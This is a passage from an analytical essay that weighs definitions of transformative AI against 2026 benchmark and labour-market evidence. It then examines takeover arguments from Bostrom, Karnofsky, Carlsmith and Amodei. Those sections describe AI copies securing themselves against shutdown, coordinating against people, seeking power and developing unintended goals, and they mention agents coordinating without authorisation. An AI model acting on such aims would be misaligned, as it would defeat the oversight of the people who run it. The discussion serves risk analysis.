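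Even a perfectly measured horizon would cover only part of Karnofsky's description of work. METR's tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR also compares AI with someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, who may need a day to do what a long-serving employee does in an hour. If software work made up 3% of a country's wages, a system that could finish any software project would cover only 3% of the work counted by a definition based on wages.

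METR has begun to test work that requires more judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", and those of models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". There are still too few such tasks to show how fast these abilities are growing.

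### How AI does at real work

AI companies have started to publish how well their agents do the work that employees give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) examines agents in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that these agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models).

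Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses Google's and OpenAI's own data to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do at work. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon for real tasks was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

The 16-minute horizon and OpenAI's 46% success at tasks of several hours could describe the same agent, because the horizon is set at 80% success. On the curve above, with the same *k* of 0.6, a system with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes has a 50% horizon of about 2.7 hours. Such an agent would be useful to a researcher who expected to check everything, but much less useful to a manager who wanted to leave it unsupervised.

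Naam's comparison is open to several objections, some of which the essay discusses. A few of the tasks may have been impossible, so a person would have failed at them too. Anthropic has published less internal data, and its models may be ahead. Employees also tend to give agents harder work as the agents improve. If they always assign tasks at the edge of what an agent can do, its success rate could stay near 50% for years while its abilities grew greatly. A definition needs a fixed set of tasks to avoid this problem.

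Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, even though the two models were roughly level on Epoch AI's capabilities index. A high score on a general index is therefore weak evidence that a model's work would satisfy an employer.

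The models tended to reuse existing ideas, accept their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so an employer could not rely on them to pick the best of several attempts.

Epoch AI is one small research organisation, and its standard may be higher than most offices'. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level in analysing a data centre. Karnofsky's definition doesn't require AI to match a specialist employer's best staff, so the contractor's level may be the fairer comparison. But the definition covers most of the world's paid work, and one kind of analysis is a very small part of that.

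Two other tests cover more occupations. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) took tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. Experienced professionals compared a model's finished work with a person's without knowing which was which. In the first results, they judged the best model's work as good as or better than the person's in just under half of cases. By December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had reached about 71% on the same measure.

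*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and game design. Judges assessed whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent met this standard on only 2.5% of projects.

The two results, just under half and 2.5%, came within about a month of each other and differed partly because they measured different kinds of work. GDPval gives the model a well-defined task and the files it needs, whereas a freelance project may require many kinds of file, several pieces of software and attention to how everything looks together. A definition that counts tasks can therefore give a far higher figure than one that counts finished projects, even for the same generation of AI.

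We can't infer much from either result about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported no GDPval score for Astra. So the company announced the AGI era without reporting a result from its own test of economically valuable work, although its charter defines AGI by such work.

### Whether AI is consistent, and how the test is set up

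Walsh's prediction about an eight-year-old received some support in November. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) compiled 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that at least one model had answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a question counted as correct only if they answered it correctly every time, across repeated tries and small variations.

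On the stricter measure, the models failed on 14% of questions instead of 2% to 4%. Someone who tries each question once would rarely see a silly mistake, but a company that asks similar questions thousands of times would see many. The exam probably overstates how often models fail at simple things in general, because the researchers started with questions that had caused trouble. It still shows where models fail, since visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A system used to read contracts might rarely have this problem, but one that inspects building sites from photographs would have it often.

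Scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. In the ARC-AGI-3 test, an AI agent explores an unfamiliar environment without instructions, works out the goal and tries to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave Astra 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, highlights the higher score.

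Both scores are legitimate. The standard harness treats every developer's model alike, which is useful for comparing them. But human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so letting a model keep its reasoning arguably makes the comparison with people fairer. For a definition of transformative AI, the relevant set-up is one that an employer could use. If the adapter is available to customers at a reasonable price, the relevant score is 99.9%.

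The foundation also found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Walsh explained that ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system adapts to new problems, which is only one part of human intelligence. The result is good evidence against the idea that models can only repeat what they learned in training, but the test doesn't measure whether they can do most people's jobs.

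### What the work costs

Astra appears to be cheap for the work it can do. *GPT-6 Astra* (Latent.Space, 2026) describes it as an automated AI engineer that costs less than $6 an hour. The reviewers, who had early access, used more than 20 billion tokens on practical jobs such as training models, labelling data and debugging software. Their figure is good evidence of a low price for this kind of work, but it comes from enthusiastic users rather than a controlled comparison with human engineers.

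Udinmwen reports that heavy users among AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. That would pay for about 160 agents running 24 hours a day at $6 an hour, so the spending could still meet Karnofsky's price condition if the agents did the work of 160 people.

### AI mathematicians and the word "unaided"

AI scientists can also meet Karnofsky's definition, and the strongest evidence for them comes from mathematics. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered million-dollar prizes. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find a proof that a smooth outside force can make the equations produce infinite speeds, and a computer checked the proof.

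According to the AGI Society, the agents ran on an internal model more capable than Astra, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify the proof. The result is therefore better evidence of what the best AI inside OpenAI can do than of what the product Brockman was announcing can do. Forecasters should specify whether they are counting internal models or released products, as laboratories may have a capability for months before customers can buy it.

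There is a dispute over how much the agents did without human help. *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, a Live Science article from September 2026, reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important idea and the agents carried it through. The agents may have found both the idea and the proof if OpenAI is right, though people still chose the problem.

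Human help is easier to identify in a result Google DeepMind posted on December 2. A team of AI agents proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of 1980s predictions in number theory. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the agents, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026).

Pagano's involvement doesn't prove that the agents needed it, since people may help just to make the work faster. The best way to find out would be to give the same agents several comparable problems, half with a mathematician's guidance and half without. If they solved 60% with guidance, then solving 55% without it would mean the guidance was a convenience, while solving only 5% would mean it was necessary.

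Even AI mathematicians that needed no human help would not meet the whole definition. Mathematicians can work entirely on a computer and check a proof conclusively, but someone developing a new kind of power station has to build prototypes, find out why they fail and decide which approach to pursue for another five years.

AI research is closer to being automated, because so much of it takes place on computers. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company estimates that its agents do three days' work for every day of work its researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*).

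Taken literally, that means agents do three quarters of the work. But according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. If those decisions are essential to research, the agents are not yet doing it unaided, however many days of work they contribute. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but even that is supposed to work under human supervision.

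### Effects on software and jobs

A large economic effect should appear first in software, since programmers adopted AI early and models are good at coding. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. At the 180% figure, programmers did 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, or more than twice as much coding per release.

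Some of the extra code may have been poor or unnecessary, but another study suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. Releases also depend on people who review the code, decide what to build and persuade customers to want it, and these steps may not have become much faster.

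The labour market has changed much less than it would in a transition comparable to the industrial revolution. HRD America reported US unemployment of 4.0% in November 2026, with payrolls down 6,000 from the month before. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That averages about 5,000 a month in a country with roughly 160 million workers. Goldman also estimated that data-centre construction had added 319,000 jobs above the earlier trend.

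Layoffs are an imperfect measure, because companies may blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, and a firm that only stops hiring isn't counted. Some occupations are already shrinking. Revelio Labs, a company that analyses workforce data, found in October 2026 that call centres around the world employed 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. The decline followed more than a decade of growth and began in rich countries, at about the time that AI chatbots spread.

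These figures are enough to conclude that AI has not yet met an effect-based definition. They are much weaker evidence about what AI *can* do, because adoption takes time and unemployment could stay low even during a large change if workers who lose their jobs find others.

### Who gets to judge

For several years, OpenAI and Microsoft could have gained or lost billions of dollars depending on whether OpenAI was judged to have built AGI. Under the terms in their joint statement of October 2025, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel of experts verified a declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 regardless.

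Under these terms, OpenAI would have benefited from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one. An independent panel reduced that conflict of interest, but the statement did not define AGI or specify a test. The experts would have had to choose a definition first, and that choice might have decided the verdict. The companies replaced the payment terms in April 2026, so when Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era five months later, what OpenAI owed Microsoft no longer depended on whether he was right.

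A new contract can remove the need to decide whether a system meets the definition, but a government or forecaster may still have to decide. Much of the best evidence belongs to the companies whose systems are being judged. In November 2026, METR published a heavily redacted assessment suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Naam says that Anthropic required METR to remove the most compelling evidence, and contrasts this with OpenAI's publication of detailed internal data. An outside judge needs access to evidence of failures as well as successes, and the right to publish both.

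It also helps to report measurements separately from the judgment about whether a system meets the definition. ARC Prize did this well by publishing both of Astra's scores, explaining the difference and leaving the question of AGI open. A forecaster can then apply a threshold chosen in advance, and anyone who prefers a different threshold can use the same measurements.

### The 2016 criteria, one by one

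The table shows verdicts as of early December 2026. To meet the definition, a system must satisfy either the jobs condition or the wages condition, as well as the conditions on working unaided and on cost.

| Criterion from 2016 | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do, unaided, everything scientists do to develop a technology that causes a transition | Not met | AI has proved major theorems, but people still direct its research and nobody has shown that it can develop such a technology alone |
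| AI can do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 | Not met | Many of these jobs are physical, and no system has shown that it can do them at scale |
| AI can do work that earned more than half of all wages in 2016 | Not met | Fully remote jobs earn only 46% of American wages, and the best models still fall short at some of that work |
| It does this work unaided | Partly met | Agents finish many well-defined software tasks alone, but fail often enough at real work that people have to check them |
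| It costs roughly what people would | Partly met | AI is often much cheaper at tasks it can complete, but the cost of checking and failed attempts is unclear for most occupations |
| Surveillance, weapons or another technology made mainly of AI becomes the main driver of a transition | Not tested | No such transition has happened, and none of these tests measures whether existing systems could cause one |
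| Rough definition: AI brings about a transition as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution | Not met | Effects on software output and employment are still far too small |

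## Using the definition in a risk argument without superintelligence

AI could do most of the world's paid work without being much cleverer than the people it replaced. The best-known argument that AI could destroy humanity assumes an intellect that greatly exceeds ours. Karnofsky argued in 2022 that ordinary human ability would be enough if there were enough copies of the AI. If he is right, virtual professionals could destroy humanity even if superintelligence never followed.

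### Two arguments about an AI takeover

Nick Bostrom developed the older argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, building on an idea from the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good suggested that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design even better machines, and human intelligence would soon be "left far behind". The superintelligence Bostrom describes could also hack software worldwide, manipulate people, make a fortune and invent weapons able to defeat any army.

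Two further claims explain why it might use these abilities against us. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant system might care only about making paperclips. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) identifies this thesis as a premise of the argument. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different final goals give a system similar reasons to preserve itself and gather resources. For example, a system can't make paperclips if people switch it off, and it can make more with more steel.

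The table reconstructs Bostrom's argument and Karnofsky's as numbered premises.

| | Bostrom's argument | Karnofsky's argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers build AI about as capable as people, including at AI research | Developers build AI that can do more or less anything a person can do from a computer |
| 2 | It improves itself, or designs better successors, until it far exceeds people in virtually every area | Its owners can afford to run hundreds of millions of copies |
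| 3 | Its abilities would let it overpower humanity, even if it started with few resources | The copies earn money, do research and acquire resources comparable to humanity's |
| 4 | It pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival | The copies have goals that conflict with ours, and they act together |
| 5 | People fail to stop it | People fail to shut down enough of the copies in time |
| Conclusion | One superior intellect defeats humanity | A very large population of human-level AIs defeats humanity |

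In a post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues only that AI *could* defeat us. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and considers what would happen next. He thinks anyone who accepts that such an attack could succeed should already be worried, because very few things could end civilisation if they tried. But he gives no reason in the post to expect an attack, so a risk argument needs separate evidence that AI systems would have that goal.

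### What large numbers can replace

Karnofsky's argument does not require runaway self-improvement, in which each AI designs a better one. Someone might doubt that this will happen, either because research tends to get harder or because training each new model takes months on scarce chips. That doubt would be a good reason to reject Bostrom's argument, but it would barely weaken Karnofsky's.

Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, defend the older argument by arguing that AI has no reason to stop improving at human level. Their best example is the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. However, a Go program can play millions of games against itself and find out immediately who won each one. A system learning to run a company may have to wait years to find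 out whether a decision was right, so it might stay near human level for longer.

Large numbers can make up for this lack of superiority. Karnofsky's several hundred million copies would outnumber Google's staff by more than a thousand to one, and the American armed forces, including reserves, by more than a hundred to one. Each copy might have the skills of a scientist, a software engineer or a financial trader. He asks readers to imagine a fast-growing population of this kind on another planet, trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet.

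The disadvantage is that the argument now depends on the copies having enough hardware, resources and coordination. Human-level copies would have to organise a takeover that a superintelligence could plan by itself. Suppose a forecaster is certain that human-level AI will arrive and gives a 20% chance that it will lead to a superintelligence able to overpower us. They also give a 60% chance that hardware will support hundreds of millions of human-level copies, a 50% chance that the copies would then acquire resources comparable to ours and, if so, a 50% chance that enough of them could work together. Karnofsky's route to AI that could defeat humanity then has a 15% chance, lower than the 20% for Bostrom's, even though it assumes much less about any single system.

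The two routes are alternatives, however. If they were independent, the chance that at least one works would be 32%. A critic who refutes the argument about superintelligence therefore removes only part of this forecaster's concern.

### Servers, rivals and a workforce of millions

An obvious objection is that people own the servers and can switch them off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, but thinks a large population of AIs would probably find a way to secure itself against shutdown. His account of how this might happen is speculative, as he says himself, and is a weak point in the argument.

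The objection is weaker if society already depends on AI. Switching off ten experimental systems would cost very little. If AI did a third of a country's work, switching it all off could reduce the country's output by about a third, and a government would hesitate to do that without clear evidence of a threat. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he compares the situation to a civil war, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success.

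Another objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so rival systems will keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this doesn't help if AIs collectively have different goals from ours and are willing to cooperate with one another. The outcome then depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans.

This reply assumes much of what the objection disputes. Suppose AI systems control 60% of the world's resources and people control 40%. If all the systems unite, they have the advantage. If systems holding half of the AI share side with people instead, the human side has 70%. Copies of one model may well have similar goals because they had the same training, but it is less clear that systems from competing companies or hostile countries would prefer one another to the people they work for. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky,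 So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that groups of AI agents coordinated without authorisation in the summer of 2026. This makes cooperation among similar systems easier to believe but is weak evidence about rival ones.

In an online forum, a critic of Karnofsky's 2036 scenario doubted that anyone could put hundreds of millions of AI copies to work so quickly. Turning research into products takes time because it requires prototypes, trials, regulatory approval and customers. If competitors catch up within six months to two years, the first developer may never find enough useful work for so many copies. It would also have to manage them. If each manager can supervise ten workers, each senior manager ten managers, and so on, 300 million workers need about 33 million managers. Copies could do the managing too, but people would then see less of what the workforce was doing.

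The critic also expected competition between the United States and China to shape how each country used its hardware. Governments might prefer military projects to the commercial research that Karnofsky imagined. Even so, the critic thought a takeover was plausible and that the argument didn't need such large numbers. A population of one million couldn't overpower humanity through numbers alone, but it would be formidable if governments had put it in charge of their weapons.

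### Why ability is not enough

A human-level workforce of any size is harmless if it does only what people want and nobody wants anything terrible. *SysAdmin* (2026) likewise says that loss of control, where people can no longer reliably correct AI systems or shut them down, requires both strong capabilities and a propensity to use them to take control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds the deployment environment as a third factor. The same model is more dangerous when it runs a power grid than when it answers questions on an isolated computer.

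*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents the balance between ability and control with a simple formula:

*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*)

*C*<sub>AI</sub> is what AI can do that has serious consequences, and *C*<sub>control</sub> is society's ability to understand, monitor, restrict and interrupt it. The gap *G* is *C*<sub>AI</sub> minus *C*<sub>control</sub>, so it grows whenever AI improves faster than control does. A growing gap doesn't prove that people have lost control, because control can still be ahead. If AI rose from 10 to 40 on an imaginary scale while control rose from 30 to 50, the gap would grow from −20 to −10.

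Control can also fail when AI is much less capable than people in many areas, if it operates on a large enough scale or makes important enough decisions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) agrees that this can happen with AI far below superintelligence, but points out that control exists at different levels. A city might be unable to correct its AI traffic system for a day and still be able to replace it the following week. Anyone arguing that losing control could lead to catastrophe has to explain why people would lose it at the higher level too.

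### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a more complete argument. It relies less than many earlier versions on extremely rapid self-improvement or on one AI coming to dominate the world. It concerns systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion.
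- **Agentic planning.** They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Their model of the world represents reasonably accurately what they could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people.

Carlsmith then argues that the following will happen by 2070, with the probability of each premise assuming that the earlier ones are true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
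2. People have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways and cause enormous damage, in total more than $1 trillion.
5. This continues until AI has permanently disempowered almost all of humanity.
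6. The result is an existential catastrophe, which means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5%. By May 2022, he had raised it to more than 10%. With six premises, a small change in the probability of each can double the combined probability. If all six were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 61% for a combined probability of 5%, and about 68% for 10%.

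A capability-based definition of transformative AI covers only part of what Carlsmith requires, as three of the imaginary systems described earlier show.

| System | Advanced capability | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual professional, about as good as the median worker | Not necessarily, because it may not beat the best humans at anything important | Yes, if it can manage long projects | Probably, since some jobs require an understanding of power |
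| Perfect predictor of protein shapes | Arguably, at one scientific task | No | No |
| Cheap surveillance of a whole population | Yes, at watching people | No | No |

Carlsmith requires above-human ability, but only at some tasks. To apply his argument to a human-level workforce, we would have to add Karnofsky's premise about numbers. The surveillance system could help a government stay in power indefinitely, but it wouldn't be seeking power itself, so we would need a different argument for this danger.

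Carlsmith also distinguishes a system that seeks power from an ordinary accident. Radioactive contamination can spread and be very hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. A planning system with the wrong objective could oppose the people trying to correct it, so the disaster might keep growing after they noticed it.

### Goals that nobody wrote down

The argument also needs a reason why a system would have the wrong objective, and Karnofsky finds one in how deep learning works. The designers of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, didn't write instructions such as "control the centre of the board". The finished program is mostly a huge collection of numbers, and it is very hard to tell from them what its objective is.

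An AI scientist trained by trial and error might learn an objective that only resembles the intended one. If its training rewards it for advancing technology, and advances often give it control of more electricity, it could learn to pursue electricity for its own sake. Nobody would notice the difference while both objectives led to the same actions, but they might lead to different actions once the system became powerful. Karnofsky compares this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced many who care more about status or enjoyment.

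This explains how a system could acquire a harmful goal without anyone intending it, and some critics deny only that this is possible. It doesn't show how often it will happen. Developers can reward a system for many things besides technological progress, including honesty and obedience, and they can check the results along the way, which no one did during evolution.

### Amodei's five kinds of risk

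Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), starts from a stated level of ability and asks what could go wrong. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can and work independently for hours, days or weeks. It has no body but can control robots and laboratory equipment. The hardware used to train it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

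Amodei then imagines 50 million such geniuses appearing as a new country in about 2027, and asks what another country's national security adviser should fear. If the geniuses think ten times as fast as people, they can do as much thinking as 500 million working at human speed. Only one of the five kinds of risk he identifies requires the AI to act on aims that no person gave it.

| Risk | What could happen | Does the AI need aims of its own? | Would the risk remain with AI no better than a median professional? |
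|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The AI acts against humanity and dominates the world | Yes, or some other destructive tendency that nobody asked for | Only with enough copies and coordination |
| Misuse for destruction | Terrorists use it to cause far more damage than they could alone | No | Partly, if they lack ordinary skills and not exceptional ones |
| Misuse for seizing power | A dictator or company uses it to dominate others | No | Yes, for example through surveillance |
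| Economic disruption | It works peacefully but causes mass unemployment or extreme concentration of wealth | No | Yes, because it could replace ordinary workers |
| Indirect effects | New technology changes the world so quickly that society becomes unstable | No | Possibly, if there are enough copies to speed up research |

The right-hand column matters because Amodei's powerful AI is well above human level and may be close to Bostrom's superintelligence. A reader who doubts that developers can build it could reject the whole scenario, even though much less capable AI could cause several of the same dangers. Unemployment, for instance, depends on whether AI can do people's jobs at an acceptable price, and most jobs don't require the ability of a Nobel Prize winner.

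On autonomy, Amodei disagrees with people who think AI will simply do as it is told and with those who think it will inevitably seek power. He believes the pessimists have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for proof. He thinks they tend to imagine a system that single-mindedly pursues a narrow goal, but Anthropic's researchers have found that models are psychologically more complicated than that and inherit many humanlike tendencies from the text they learn from.

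He is still worried, because some of those tendencies could be dangerous. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or decide that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals. His argument therefore depends less on instrumental convergence than Bostrom's does, but it is harder to turn into a probability, because a model could go wrong in many ways and there is no obvious way to count them.

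By September 2026, Amodei was calling on AI companies and countries to pace the development of the most advanced AI, and warning that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Franzen (2026) reports these statements in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, but is more afraid of people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill one another. Someone who shares that view has rejected one of Amodei's five risks but accepted at least one of the others, so they should still count as concerned about transformative AI.

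### Checking that a word keeps its meaning

A risk argument can look valid only because an important word changes its meaning between premises. Here is an example:

1. Companies will probably build transformative AI by 2035.
2. Transformative AI puts most people out of work.
3. Therefore, most people will probably be out of work soon after 2035.

A writer can check the argument by replacing the term with its definition each time it appears. The claim about 2035 is most plausible under a capability-based definition, and the claim about unemployment is most plausible under an effect-based one. If both claims use the capability-based definition, the argument lacks the premise that employers will adopt the AI. If both use the effect-based definition, the date becomes much less certain. The writer has to choose one definition, judge both premises again and add any that are missing.

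The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon apply this kind of check to the word "intelligence" in the argument for superintelligence. They summarise the argument as follows:

1. Developers could realistically build superintelligent AI, and people would be unable to control it.
2. An AI could have any goal, however intelligent it was.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

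Müller and Cannon think each premise is true, but for a different sense of "intelligence". The claim about control concerns *general* intelligence, which covers the whole range of human thought and more. The claim about goals (the orthogonality thesis) concerns *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find effective ways of reaching a given goal.

If both premises are about general intelligence, orthogonality becomes doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and give up bizarre or immoral ones, so a system far more intelligent than us should be able to do so too. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, it is less clear why the system would escape our control. A chess program finds excellent moves but considers nothing beyond the board. It would have to look at its situation more broadly to work out that it could win more often by seizing the electricity supply. Müller and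 Cannon ask why a system that can do this would not also question whether winning at chess is worth so much.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligence could think about ethics, but its only standard for deciding whether to change its goal would be the goal it already has. Suppose an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible considers switching to protecting ecosystems. It expects a trillion paperclips if it keeps its present goal and a million if it switches, so it will keep its goal, however well it understands the case for ecosystems.

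Häggström adds that understanding a claim is different from accepting it. A more intelligent person is no more likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. Similarly, an AI that values only winning at Go could understand the statement "killing everyone is bad" and reject it, because by its own standard the deaths don't matter. He acknowledges that this may be wrong if there are objective moral truths, but leaves that question open.

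This is a good reply if AI has a single fixed goal. It is less convincing for systems like those Amodei describes, which have many conflicting tendencies and might resolve the conflicts by reflecting on them. But reflection could also make such a system worse, as in his example of a model whose reasoning about animal welfare leads it to conclude that it should exterminate humanity.

The dispute matters less to Karnofsky's argument, which requires only that systems with roughly human abilities can have harmful goals. It doesn't require every level of intelligence to be compatible with every goal. People can reflect on ethics, and some have still started wars and committed massacres. Müller and Cannon claim only that humans sometimes revise their goals. They also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, perhaps a catastrophe, if people design or use it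 badly.

The orthogonality thesis can also change its meaning. The forum post *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes the claim that a superintelligence *could* have almost any goal from the claim that it is *likely* to have a hostile one. Bostrom's arguments support the weaker claim, but we need the stronger one to decide how urgent the problem is. Similarly, a dog of any size could be vicious, but we can infer little from that about a breed selected for gentleness over fifty generations. To estimate the risk from AI, we need evidence about the goals that training produces.

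### Narayanan and Kapoor on capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the debate confuses capability with power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they describe a causal chain in which AI systems become more capable, their capability may give them more power, and their power may lead people to lose control of them. They expect capability to keep increasing indefinitely, so they look for ways to break the chain after the first step.

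Researchers who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that very capable systems will become powerful, and try to ensure that the systems use that power well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. They recommend methods that engineers already use elsewhere, such as audits, continuous monitoring, actions that people can reverse, and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety limit. Under the principle of "least privilege", a system has access only to what it needs. An AI bookkeeper might be able to read invoices but not transfer money.

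Carlsmith gives another reason to separate capability from power. Intelligence doesn't automatically bring power over every less intelligent species. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but have never controlled the fate of mice. This example counters the argument, often made, that a more intelligent AI would control our fate because human intelligence gave us control over the fate of chimpanzees.

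Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, Bostrom's superintelligence would lack one of its most useful abilities. This limit would matter less for Karnofsky's copies, since he assumes each has only human ability.

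Their case has gaps, some of which they acknowledge. They exclude military AI, where secrecy and rivalry could make safeguards harder to enforce. They expect competition to favour well-controlled products because unreliable AI is bad for business, but they also recognise that companies will always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks without interruption. Safeguards can make AI less useful, as when an AI bookkeeper isn't allowed to make payments.

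People may also hand over power voluntarily. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* discusses an interview in which Narayanan seemed to imagine a fairly near future where chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. An AI that could make those decisions would be very capable, so his disagreement with the pessimists is mainly about whether people would remain in charge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI undermines human oversight, from passive loss, in which people come to rely on AI too heavily. Executives who always followed an AI's advice would be at risk of the passive kind, even if they kept the legal right to refuse.

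Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, objects that gradual impact doesn't make AI similar to earlier technologies. The criticism is reasonable because slow adoption gives people more time to build safeguards but doesn't ensure that the safeguards will work against a system that can plan.

By November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were giving more attention to how far AI might change society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take self-improvement seriously enough to test for it, although expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote in their first experiments. They still expect people and organisations to set the pace of change. They see training AI to behave well as only one defence among many, and think the most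 neglected is society's resilience, its ability to withstand harm and recover.

Their use of "transformative" needs the same check as their use of "intelligence". In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor described electricity and the internet as both transformative and "normal". On the scale that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed, electricity is transformative but not *radically* transformative, so AI that is transformative in this sense would not meet Karnofsky's standard. Anyone who quotes Kapoor and colleagues as agreeing that transformative AI is coming should explain which standard applies.

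### Setting risk aside because general intelligence is far off

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) recommends that policymakers spend most of their time on more urgent problems. The essay accepts that a generally intelligent or superintelligent system could be extremely dangerous, but judges that such systems are a long way off and that the harm from "narrow" systems is limited to particular areas. It concludes that there is plenty of time to work on existential risk.

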